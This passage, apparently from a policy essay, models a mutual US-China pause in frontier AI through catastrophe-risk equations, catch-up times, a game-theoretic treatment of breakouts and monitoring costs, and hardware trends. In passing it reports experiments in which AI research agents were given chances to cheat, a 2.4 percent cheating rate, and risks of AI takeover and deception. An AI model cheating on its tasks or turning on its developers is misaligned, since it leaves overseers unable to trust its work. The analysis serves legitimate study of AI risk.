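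Here $s$ is the share of compute used for safety research, and $\sigma$ is 0.086 a month. Every 0.69 added to $S$ halves the danger. Without a pause, the developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, so the bracketed term equals one and a year of research adds 1.03 to $S$. That multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by $e^{-1.03}$, or about 0.36.

If a pause moves the half of all compute that normally goes to capability research into safety research, safety gets eleven times its usual share. Learning runs only 2.16 times as fast, because the part that depends on safety compute grows with the square root of that compute. A year of such a pause reduces the later danger to about 11% of what it would otherwise be. If every chip serves customers instead, learning continues at half the usual speed, because developers still learn from the models in use.

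Gan estimates the following chances of catastrophe if both states pause but continue safety research. The two columns differ in how long AI would take to go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts if development ran at full speed.

| Length of mutual pause | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| No pause (race) | 80% | 87% |
| 12 months | 27% | not reported |
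| 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |
| 48 months | 1.5% | not reported |

In the faster case, the first year of the pause removes 53 percentage points of risk, the second 20 and the third fewer than five. The slower case leaves more risk after the same pause. Of the 10 points that remain after 36 months, about nine come from the follower's systems, because Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive.

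The table is still based on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the 7 percent figure rises to 79 percent. Some of that increase depends on whether safety findings reach the other country. In a simulation where only the leader pauses and both programmes run to completion, the risk is 94 percent, but it falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

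The inputs are all assumptions or judgements. The AI Futures Project gave three "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The three were 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent chance of AI takeover in that time, and a chance of about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan then set $\sigma$ so that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute and the usual 5 percent in safety, would also lower the risk to 40 percent.

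But the assessors' scheme isn't a pause. Under it, companies would withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs and pay for closer monitoring, and some of the expected improvement would come from those precautions. The equation counts all of that improvement as the result of a year of research, so it may overstate what research achieves.

Estimates of the starting risk also differ. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates between 5 and 10 percent.

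The companion paper is more useful where it treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. Suppose regulators want to keep the risk below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If $a$ is the true productivity of research relative to the fitted rate, then even with every chip working on safety this takes at least

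$$T_{\min} = \frac{17.2}{a} \text{ months.}$$

Meeting the limit would take nearly three years if research is half as productive as the fitted rate ($a = 0.5$), and more than 14 years if it is a tenth as productive. As $a$ approaches zero, no pause is long enough. In this model, easy, hard and intractable alignment correspond to different values of $a$. Development would take 18 months anyway, so a leader that can delay by at most one year has 30 months in all and cannot meet the limit if $a$ is below 0.57. A longer mutual pause could work at lower values of $a$, which is a better reason to want one than any single percentage in the table.

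Nobody has measured $a$, and experiments like the one on deception don't establish it. $S$ measures protection against catastrophe from future systems, and nothing shows that this danger falls in proportion to a small model's failures on a benchmark. It would not if some failures stayed hidden from the benchmark. If the danger did fall in proportion, achieving 85 percent of the possible improvement would leave 15 percent of the original shortfall. In Gan's units, that would be a gain of 1.9 in $S$, equal to 22 months of ordinary safety research, from a two-day run.

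### Whether findings would carry over to stronger systems

The main objection to all research of this kind is that its results may not apply to the systems people worry about. In 2023, the debate over this objection was partly about whether theory had been useful. Belrose cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an example of theory that had led to dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had been right about some things and had even described something like the direction later research took. Astral Codex Ten concluded that some of the theory had been useful, but that most of Bostrom's guesses about practical research now seemed out of date.

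Supporters of the "surgical" pause accepted much of Belrose's point, which was one reason they wanted to pause late. They admitted that people might not recognise the right moment, and advised caution about when to pause and for how long. Belrose also worried that safety experiments would need government approval and be slowed by this, as medical research is. The approval rules in the MIRI draft suggest that this worry was reasonable.

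Researchers now have much stronger models than GPT-4, so they no longer lack material to study. Some evidence also suggests that alignment methods transfer between models. The methods worked on models 4.7 times larger, and Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the result came close to the released model's alignment scores, though the comparison covered just the ten failures in the study. The approach can therefore work on a model near the frontier, but a new design, or a system that is better than people at concealing things, would be a much harder test.

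During a pause, researchers could develop an alignment method on an old model, write down how well they expect it to work on a newer one, and then check. Repeating this across existing generations of models would show how much of a method's protection usually survives a step up in capability. Predictions about models beyond the frontier would still be extrapolations, but governments would have a record of how reliable such extrapolations had been.

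In the companion paper, Gan simulates what happens when safety knowledge loses value as AI improves. If all of it carries over to the final system, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute used for safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If only half carries over, the pause reduces the chance to about 31 percent, which is double the remaining risk but still makes the pause well worth having. If nearly all of the knowledge lost its value, as in the transformer example, the pause would have very little benefit.

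In Gan's simulations, pausing at the start is usually at least as good as pausing later. Waiting brings a real gain only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is about month nine of the 18, which lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27 percent. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late, when progress is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with the research.

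Waiting too long is a more serious mistake. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. A pause that begins after about month 17 increases the total risk, even if the freed compute goes to safety research, because the system already in use is dangerous and little development remains that could be made safer with the new knowledge.

The case for a late pause depends on how much AI would improve the research. A tripling is tiny compared with the billion fast AI researchers Kokotajlo has in mind. If he is right, a pause that begins before such systems exist would miss most of the safety research it could have produced. But if the MIRI researchers are right that these systems may be misaligned, much of that research could be worthless or deliberately misleading.

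Experiments on existing models can address part of this disagreement by giving AI agents that do research chances to cheat and seeing how often they take them. The 2.4 percent that Chen and colleagues found is fairly low, but the agents were working on small problems with clear scores, and another program was reading their code.

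## Why each state hesitates to stop alone and might stop together

The United States could stop frontier training without asking China, and its companies could spend the time on safety research. The main obstacle is the fear of losing its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, an AI regulation researcher at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before a slowdown felt safe. Nobody had a clear answer. American policymakers seem to assume that a larger lead is always better, and Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

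A better answer requires knowing how far behind China is now and how long it would take to catch up with a rival that had stopped.

### How far ahead the United States is

The usual way to measure the American lead is to look up when an American model first did as well as a new Chinese one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

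Estimates for 2026 mostly fall in the same range. In tests limited to cybersecurity tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Using its broader index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, though this compares release policies, not countries.

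The lead may have grown again since then. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The gap could reach nine months if American companies prevent more distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

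Other reports give the lead as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and even a small difference may take months to close. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The lead in months is the useful figure for a pause, because it bears on how long the leader can wait.

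Benchmarks may make the follower look closer than it is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, but those results were published by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts that model's scores as genuine but judges it probably narrower than its American rivals. None of these comparisons includes unreleased systems.

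In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's lead over China in compute at a factor of ten, worth one to two years. But American companies divide their chips among many projects. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It therefore expected China to be only three to six months behind even if America had five times as much compute in total. It warned that China could catch up, or even take the lead, by concentrating its chips better than America does. A pause by America alone would give China time to do that.

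### Why a six-month lead can allow a twelve-month pause

The estimates above are of the raw lead, meaning how many months ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. A leader thinking of stopping needs to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would take to reach the leader's level once the leader stops. Gan shows that the two can differ greatly if the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader.

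Let $G$ be the gap in capability. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount $a$ each month. Diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's published, copied or stolen advances, closes a share $\delta$ of whatever gap remains. Once the leader stops, the gap therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -a - \delta G.$$

Starting from an initial gap $G_0$, the solution is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}.$$

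The follower catches up when $G(t) = 0$. If $u = \delta G_0 / a$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, this happens after

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta} \text{ months.}$$

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was then advancing by $a + \delta G_0$ a month, so its raw lag was $L = G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$ months. Dividing one by the other gives

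$$\frac{T^*}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

If the follower copies almost nothing, $u$ is close to zero and the catch-up time is nearly equal to the raw lead. For the catch-up time to be twice the raw lead, $u$ must be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 points and the raw lead is six months. Before the halt, the follower gains about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but its gains from diffusion shrink as less remains to copy, so after six months it is still 31 points behind. By the end it gains only the 3.4 points a month from its own research, and it catches up in month 12.

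In Gan's fuller simulation, which also lets compute grow, a leader six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower catches up if diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That falls to 9.1 months at 61 percent, 7.6 months at 41 percent, and six months with no diffusion.

The 81 percent is inferred rather than measured. The AI Futures Project proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make those figures consistent. Even in the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94 percent with a four-month lead, but only 58 percent with an eight-month lead. The 12-month figure is therefore a judgement about how dependent China is, and a government with a six-month lead that doubts this dependence should plan for a shorter pause.

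By protecting its secrets, the leader can lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion raises that time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. A follower that relies heavily on copying takes longer to catch up because its own research is weak, and if that research stays equally weak, having less to copy slows it further.

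A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when both have the same capability. The leader could keep its lead by putting only 0.86 percent of its compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. But if the leader moves that slowly, the follower eventually comes so close that the leader would have almost no time to respond to anything the follower did.

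### Whether China would slow down too

A pause by the leader would be much safer if it also slowed the follower. The Substack essay *America First* points out a tension between two common beliefs: that China would overtake America if America slowed down, and that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If the second belief is largely true, an American slowdown might slow everyone else too, without a treaty.

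The AI Futures Project similarly argued in August 2026 that if American companies built less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to distil and less worth stealing. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation, but the project now thinks the reverse order may be better. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo also thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. If China adopted similar rules, America could respond in kind, and if China sped up, America could loosen its own rules.

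Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies depend on American models. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract capabilities from American models, The Korea Times reported. Later that autumn, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and the American government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through Asian data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, and the Chinese models fell further behind. That is what we would expect if Chinese companies depended on American models, but the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from reduced distillation and how much from the chip shortage. American companies also released stronger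 models in the same months. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

Evidence also suggests that China is making progress independently. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. Business Today reported that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American share fell from 64 to 46. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so China's progress does not depend on any single company. DeepSeek is also trying to replace American chips with Huawei's.

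Qian doubts that China's other supposed advantages would matter during a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but cheap power can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Chinese and American companies begin training on largely the same internet data, so China's supposed advantage in data is small.

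China probably depends on American advances enough that a halt would slow it, but not enough to stop it. A follower with no research of its own ($a = 0$) would approach a halted leader without ever reaching it, but China's record shows that it does some original research. Gan also fixes the follower's research effort in advance. If Chinese companies ran out of things to copy, they could move the people and chips used for copying into original research and catch up sooner than the formula predicts. *America First*, which calls its own case speculation, suggests measuring how much of each foreign model depends on public American ones. That measurement would be more useful than another ranking of models for estimating how long a unilateral pause could safely last.

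How the leader slows down also matters. In Gan's simulations, two of the domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when its systems are already dangerous, so the follower draws close and its programme becomes dangerous too. A fixed limit on compute does better because it spreads the delay more evenly. A limit that allows 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety lowers the chance to 41 percent. But if the follower's programme remains a danger even after the leader succeeds, the chance is 86 percent under this limit, compared with 99 percent in a race.

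These simulations assume that China ignores the American example. Kokotajlo's proposal depends on China accepting the invitation to match it, so China would need a reason to accept.

### Why both states race without monitoring

Gan treats this as a game in which each state either pauses or advances. Survival adds 1 to a state's payoff, and full control over AI adds a further 4. The two states split control equally unless one advances while the other pauses. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances, and 40 percent if both advance.

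If both pause, each state receives $0.9 \times (1 + 2) - 0.2 = 2.5$. If both advance, each receives $0.6 \times (1 + 2) - 0.8 = 1.0$. A state that advances while its rival pauses receives $0.8 \times (1 + 4) - 0.8 = 3.2$, and the rival receives $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
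| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both states would rather pause together than race. But if its rival pauses, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each state therefore does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does not solve it because neither state has a reason to keep the promise.

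Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The reasoning depends mostly on the order of the four payoffs, and even that order is open to doubt for the follower. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause that the leader observes in full. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems but then has nobody to copy, and the leader still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. The follower would gain the full 3.2 only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example if it could use its stronger AI before the leader recovered. If only the final winner benefited, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

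### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

With monitoring, a state that cheats risks discovery, after which its rival can start training again. Suppose monitors would discover a breakout at an average rate of $m$ findings a month, and the rival has a response window of $w$ months in which a discovery still helps. The chance that the breakout stays hidden throughout the window is $e^{-mw}$. A successful breakout pays 3.2, while one that monitors catch in time leads to a race, which pays 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

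$$1.0 + 2.2\,e^{-mw} \leq 2.5.$$

Rearranging gives

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w} = \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

The figure 0.383 measures the temptation to break out. With a 12-month window, monitoring must produce at least $0.383 / 12$, or about 0.032, findings a month, which is one every 31 months on average. That gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, but this is enough because a state caught cheating loses so much. The average payoff from cheating is then $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2$, or about 2.5, no better than keeping the agreement. The 12-month window applies only at the start of the pause, since it shrinks as chips accumulate.

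By the same calculation, a state that tried a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Deterrence works by making an attempt unattractive, so it fails if a government values control more than the model assumes or wrongly thinks it can avoid the inspectors. A cautious rival would want a breakout to be much less likely to succeed. Keeping the chance of success below 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence.

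Monitoring also costs money, and each state can refuse to pay. Before that cost, an agreement is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of $m$ findings a month costs each state $27m$, so neither will accept more than $1.5/27 = 0.056$ findings a month. The minimum rate of 0.032 costs 0.86 and leaves each state with a total of 1.64, which is still better than racing. Even at the maximum rate the states would accept, a breakout would succeed 51 percent of the time. Monitoring would have to be about three and a half times cheaper for them to accept enough of it to meet the 10 percent standard.

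The real maximum may be lower, because Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a state's security. But the game covers only a single round of decisions. If the two states expect to renew the agreement many times, each has more to lose by cheating now, and less monitoring might be enough.

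Deterrence also requires each state to believe that its rival would resume training after discovering a violation. With the payoffs above, the rival would, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But when Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulations, a race from the start is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than join it. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive. If governments think the danger is small, as in the version where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the threat works from the first day, but an agreement is worth so little that the two states will barely pay for the monitoring.

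An agreement is also harder to keep if one side expects to lose the race. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and its temptation rises from 0.38 to 0.57. Deterring the follower at the start then takes 0.048 findings a month, close to the 0.051 it would pay for. The leader might do better to offer the follower a larger share of the benefits than to insist on terms that reflect its lead.

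### When the problem is one of assurance

In an assurance problem, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. To pause together, each state must convince the other that it will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to remove the incentive to race while the other pauses.

Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. At 0.05 findings a month, which both states would still pay for, breaking out while the rival pauses is worth 2.2 on average, less than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement. A state that pauses while its rival advances still receives only about 0.8, compared with 1.0 for racing. (These figures leave out the cost of monitoring, which is the same in every case.) Each state will therefore comply if it expects the other to, but two suspicious governments could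 still abandon the agreement and end up in a race that neither wanted.

Fear of AI itself can have the same effect without any monitoring. If catastrophe is equally likely whether one state advances or both do, and Gan's other inputs stay the same, the states face a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below 34 percent. Between 34 and 70 percent they face an assurance problem, because the danger makes advancing alone worth less than a mutual pause. Above 70 percent, a state does better to stop whatever its rival does. The exact boundaries depend on invented payoffs, but the order would be the same for a wide range of them.

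This helps explain why people who agree on the logic of the game disagree about the prospects for a pause. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them. A government that believed this would have little temptation to cheat. Kokotajlo contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to explode on their owners by accident and which a president could not easily use to seize power at home. If the takeover risk were 25 percent, as Samotsvety estimates, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would act on its own estimate of the risk, and the two estimates may differ. If Washington thinks the risk is 50 percent and Beijing thinks it is 10 percent, only Beijing would need to be deterred from cheating.

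Earlier models of AI races mostly concern how much safety the competitors give up for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams that each choose how much precaution to take. The winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. More teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about each other's capabilities can all increase the danger. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races between states. According to Gan, their 2024 paper examines how the risk depends on what states know about each other's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be.

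Gan adds diffusion, the passage of time and a pause that the two sides can monitor. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team that learns a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, but during a monitored pause, information about the rival makes cheating unprofitable. If the pause collapsed, though, inspections would already have shown each side how close the other was. Armstrong's model implies that the race that followed could then be more dangerous than if there had been no agreement.

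The difference between the two problems also affects whether the United States, as the leader, should pause first. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would do better to keep training during an American pause. In an assurance problem, the pause could give China evidence that the United States would keep a joint agreement. That evidence would be more convincing if the pause put more of the American lead at risk. If the United States stopped for three months when China needed 12 months to catch up, it would risk little of its lead, and Chinese officials would learn little about whether it would keep an agreement that lasted for years.

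## What happens when chips keep improving and the follower catches up

A mutual pause would freeze the capability of the best AI systems, but chip factories would keep running unless the two states agreed otherwise. Compute could then grow in both countries, allowing either to resume training at a faster pace than when it stopped. China might also narrow its hardware gap with the United States if its own chip industry improved or the United States sold it better chips. Either change would matter even if the other didn't happen.

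### The hardware gap in 2026

The United States has a large advantage in computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee a similar figure in April, $650 billion for four of those companies. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, about a twelfth of what those four companies planned to spend in one year.

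China's chip industry is growing quickly. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, a market where Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, plans to deliver 500,000. These counts overstate China's progress because each chip has less processing power, memory and bandwidth than Nvidia's current ones. Chan does not expect the gap per chip to close in the foreseeable future. Huawei partly makes up for it by wiring hundreds of chips into one system. This uses more electricity than a comparable American system, but China has plenty of electricity.

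Manufacturing is the tightest limit. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and export rules keep these machines out of China. Chinese chipmakers instead print each layer several times with older equipment, which ruins many chips and raises the cost of the rest. They still hope to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report that Chan cites. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

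The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and added to the rules in 2023. The Trump administration later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, but in autumn 2026 the government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term. They have also pushed Chinese AI companies to work with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which he expects may speed up the country's chip industry over the longer run. If he is right, the controls would become less effective during a pause of several years.

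### Why frozen systems become easier to overtake

In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, and quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. A country that resumed training after one year would therefore do research twice as fast as when the pause began, and after two years, four times as fast.

Now suppose the follower breaks out in month 12. It has the same systems as in month 0, faces the same frozen leader and copies from it at the same rate, but its own research runs twice as fast. In the previous section's example, the follower gained 3.4 points a month from its own research and needed 12 months to catch up. The simple catch-up formula used there gives 8.2 months if the follower's research speed doubles and 5.1 if it quadruples. Gan's fuller simulation, in which chips also accumulate during the breakout, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

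A comparison of the two countries' best systems would show no change over those two years, but inspectors would have to detect a breakout sooner as the pause went on. If the follower broke out on the first day and inspectors took ten months to find out, the leader could still restart while ahead. If the follower broke out in month 12 and inspectors took just as long, it would already have been ahead for more than a month when they found out.

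Faster detection costs money, so in the model the pause eventually stops being worthwhile. The table uses the same invented payoffs as before, with racing worth 1.0 to each state.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter a breakout | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
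| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

To deter a breakout, monitors must produce $0.383/w$ findings a month, where $w$ is the response window, and neither state will pay for more than 0.0556. The shortest window that both can afford to guard is therefore

$$w = \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.9 \text{ months.}$$

The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout in month 24, but by then it would cost so much that both states would rather race.

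The model allows a pause somewhat longer than 18.9 months. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so a follower who breaks out in month 19 has 17 more months to overtake a leader that is still paused. At month 18.9 the follower still needs 6.9 months, so if the two states had planned from the start to end the pause by about month 25, the leader would restart before a late breakout could succeed. This is an extrapolation, because Gan's payoffs don't cover a follower that cheats near the end and enters the resumed race a little closer to the leader. Still, it suggests that a fixed end date can partly substitute for inspectors. It would help much less in Plan A's final pause, which would last five years, from 2035 to 2040.

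### What moves the date

The result depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how quickly a state can restart training once it learns of a breakout. A month spent arguing over the evidence or getting a data centre ready shortens the window by a month.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | One month's delay | Two months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
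| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Twice the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At half the baseline cost and with no delay, the agreement lasts as long as it needs to, because by month 31.8 the scheduled restart is due sooner than the follower would catch up. At twice the baseline cost, no agreement can begin. Nobody knows what a unit of monitoring would cost, so the table cannot show which row applies. At the baseline cost, removing a two-month delay adds eight months to the agreement, so governments would gain a lot from deciding beforehand how they would respond to a finding.

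The growth of compute matters about as much. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, it would take at least twice as long to reach any given speed, and by Gan's equations the agreement would hold beyond month 37, past the end of the planned pause. If compute stopped growing, the window would not shrink at all. The speed of AI development has little effect. When Gan doubles the length of full-speed development from 18 months to 36, the agreement lasts until month 19.1 instead of month 18.9.

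China would also have to worry about a breakout by the United States. Gan initially assumes that China has a fixed 12 months to respond, but American compute grows too, and a secret American programme would have far more of it. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough to make an American breakout decisive, China's window would close first, and the agreement would hold only until month 12.4.

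Gan's example may be too pessimistic in assuming that the follower's secret programme speeds up in step with the whole country's compute. If inspectors trace new chips from the factory to declared data centres, a hidden project would be limited to roughly the chips it hid at the start. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a July 2026 survey of responses by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the Plan A team wrote that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. Better algorithms would still make those chips more useful every year, and *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. But the shrinking window probably matters most if a government expels the inspectors and returns its declared data centres to training. The other side would notice quickly, but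 it might not be able to restart in time if its own research teams had been dispersed or reassigned.

Gan's dates also assume milder risks than the simulations do. With the simulated figures, a race is at first too dangerous for the leader to join, so the agreement cannot start until month 6.1. It then holds only until month 10.4, because the safety research that makes a race less dangerous also reduces the benefit of avoiding one. Even if full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, both states would keep the agreement only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 at half the monitoring cost.

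So the exact month deserves little weight. The shrinking is more robust, because it requires only that compute keeps growing and the follower does some research of its own.

### If China catches up in hardware

So far the follower has depended on the leader for 81 percent of its progress. With more chips, it would do more of its own research. Gan models this by keeping the follower six months behind while replacing diffusion from the leader with the follower's own research. The second column gives the speed of that research as a fraction of the leader's speed at the same level of capability.

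| Progress that comes from diffusion | Speed of own research | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Never |
| None (equal compute) | 1.00 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Never |

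Better chips shorten the window at the start and then make it shrink faster. Extra chips don't stop copying from slowing down as the follower runs out of things to copy, but every new chip helps original research, which has no such slowdown. After 24 months, the follower in the top row has 48 percent of its original catch-up time left, while a follower that copies nothing has 28 percent.

China may already be further down this table than the baseline implies. The follower in the top row does as much original research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's compute at ten times China's. Under the model's rule, a tenth of the chips gives about a third of the research speed ($\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$), which falls between the second and third rows. Chinese companies may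 use their chips less efficiently or spread them over more projects, and either would move China back up the table. But if the comparison is roughly right, an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost would last months rather than a year and a half.

For a follower that copies nothing, the catch-up time has a simple form. If it is $L$ months behind, its research runs at a fraction $\kappa$ of the leader's speed, and it breaks out in month $d$, it needs

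$$T(d) = \frac{12}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left[1 + \frac{\left(1 - 2^{-L/12}\right)2^{-d/12}}{\kappa}\right] \text{ months.}$$

A larger lead in capability can therefore make up for a smaller lead in chips, and vice versa. For an agreement to start at the baseline cost, the leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half its compute ($\kappa = 0.71$), or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter ($\kappa = 0.5$). If the leader let its rival's compute rise from half its own to equal, it would need more than four extra months of capability lead to be as safe as before.

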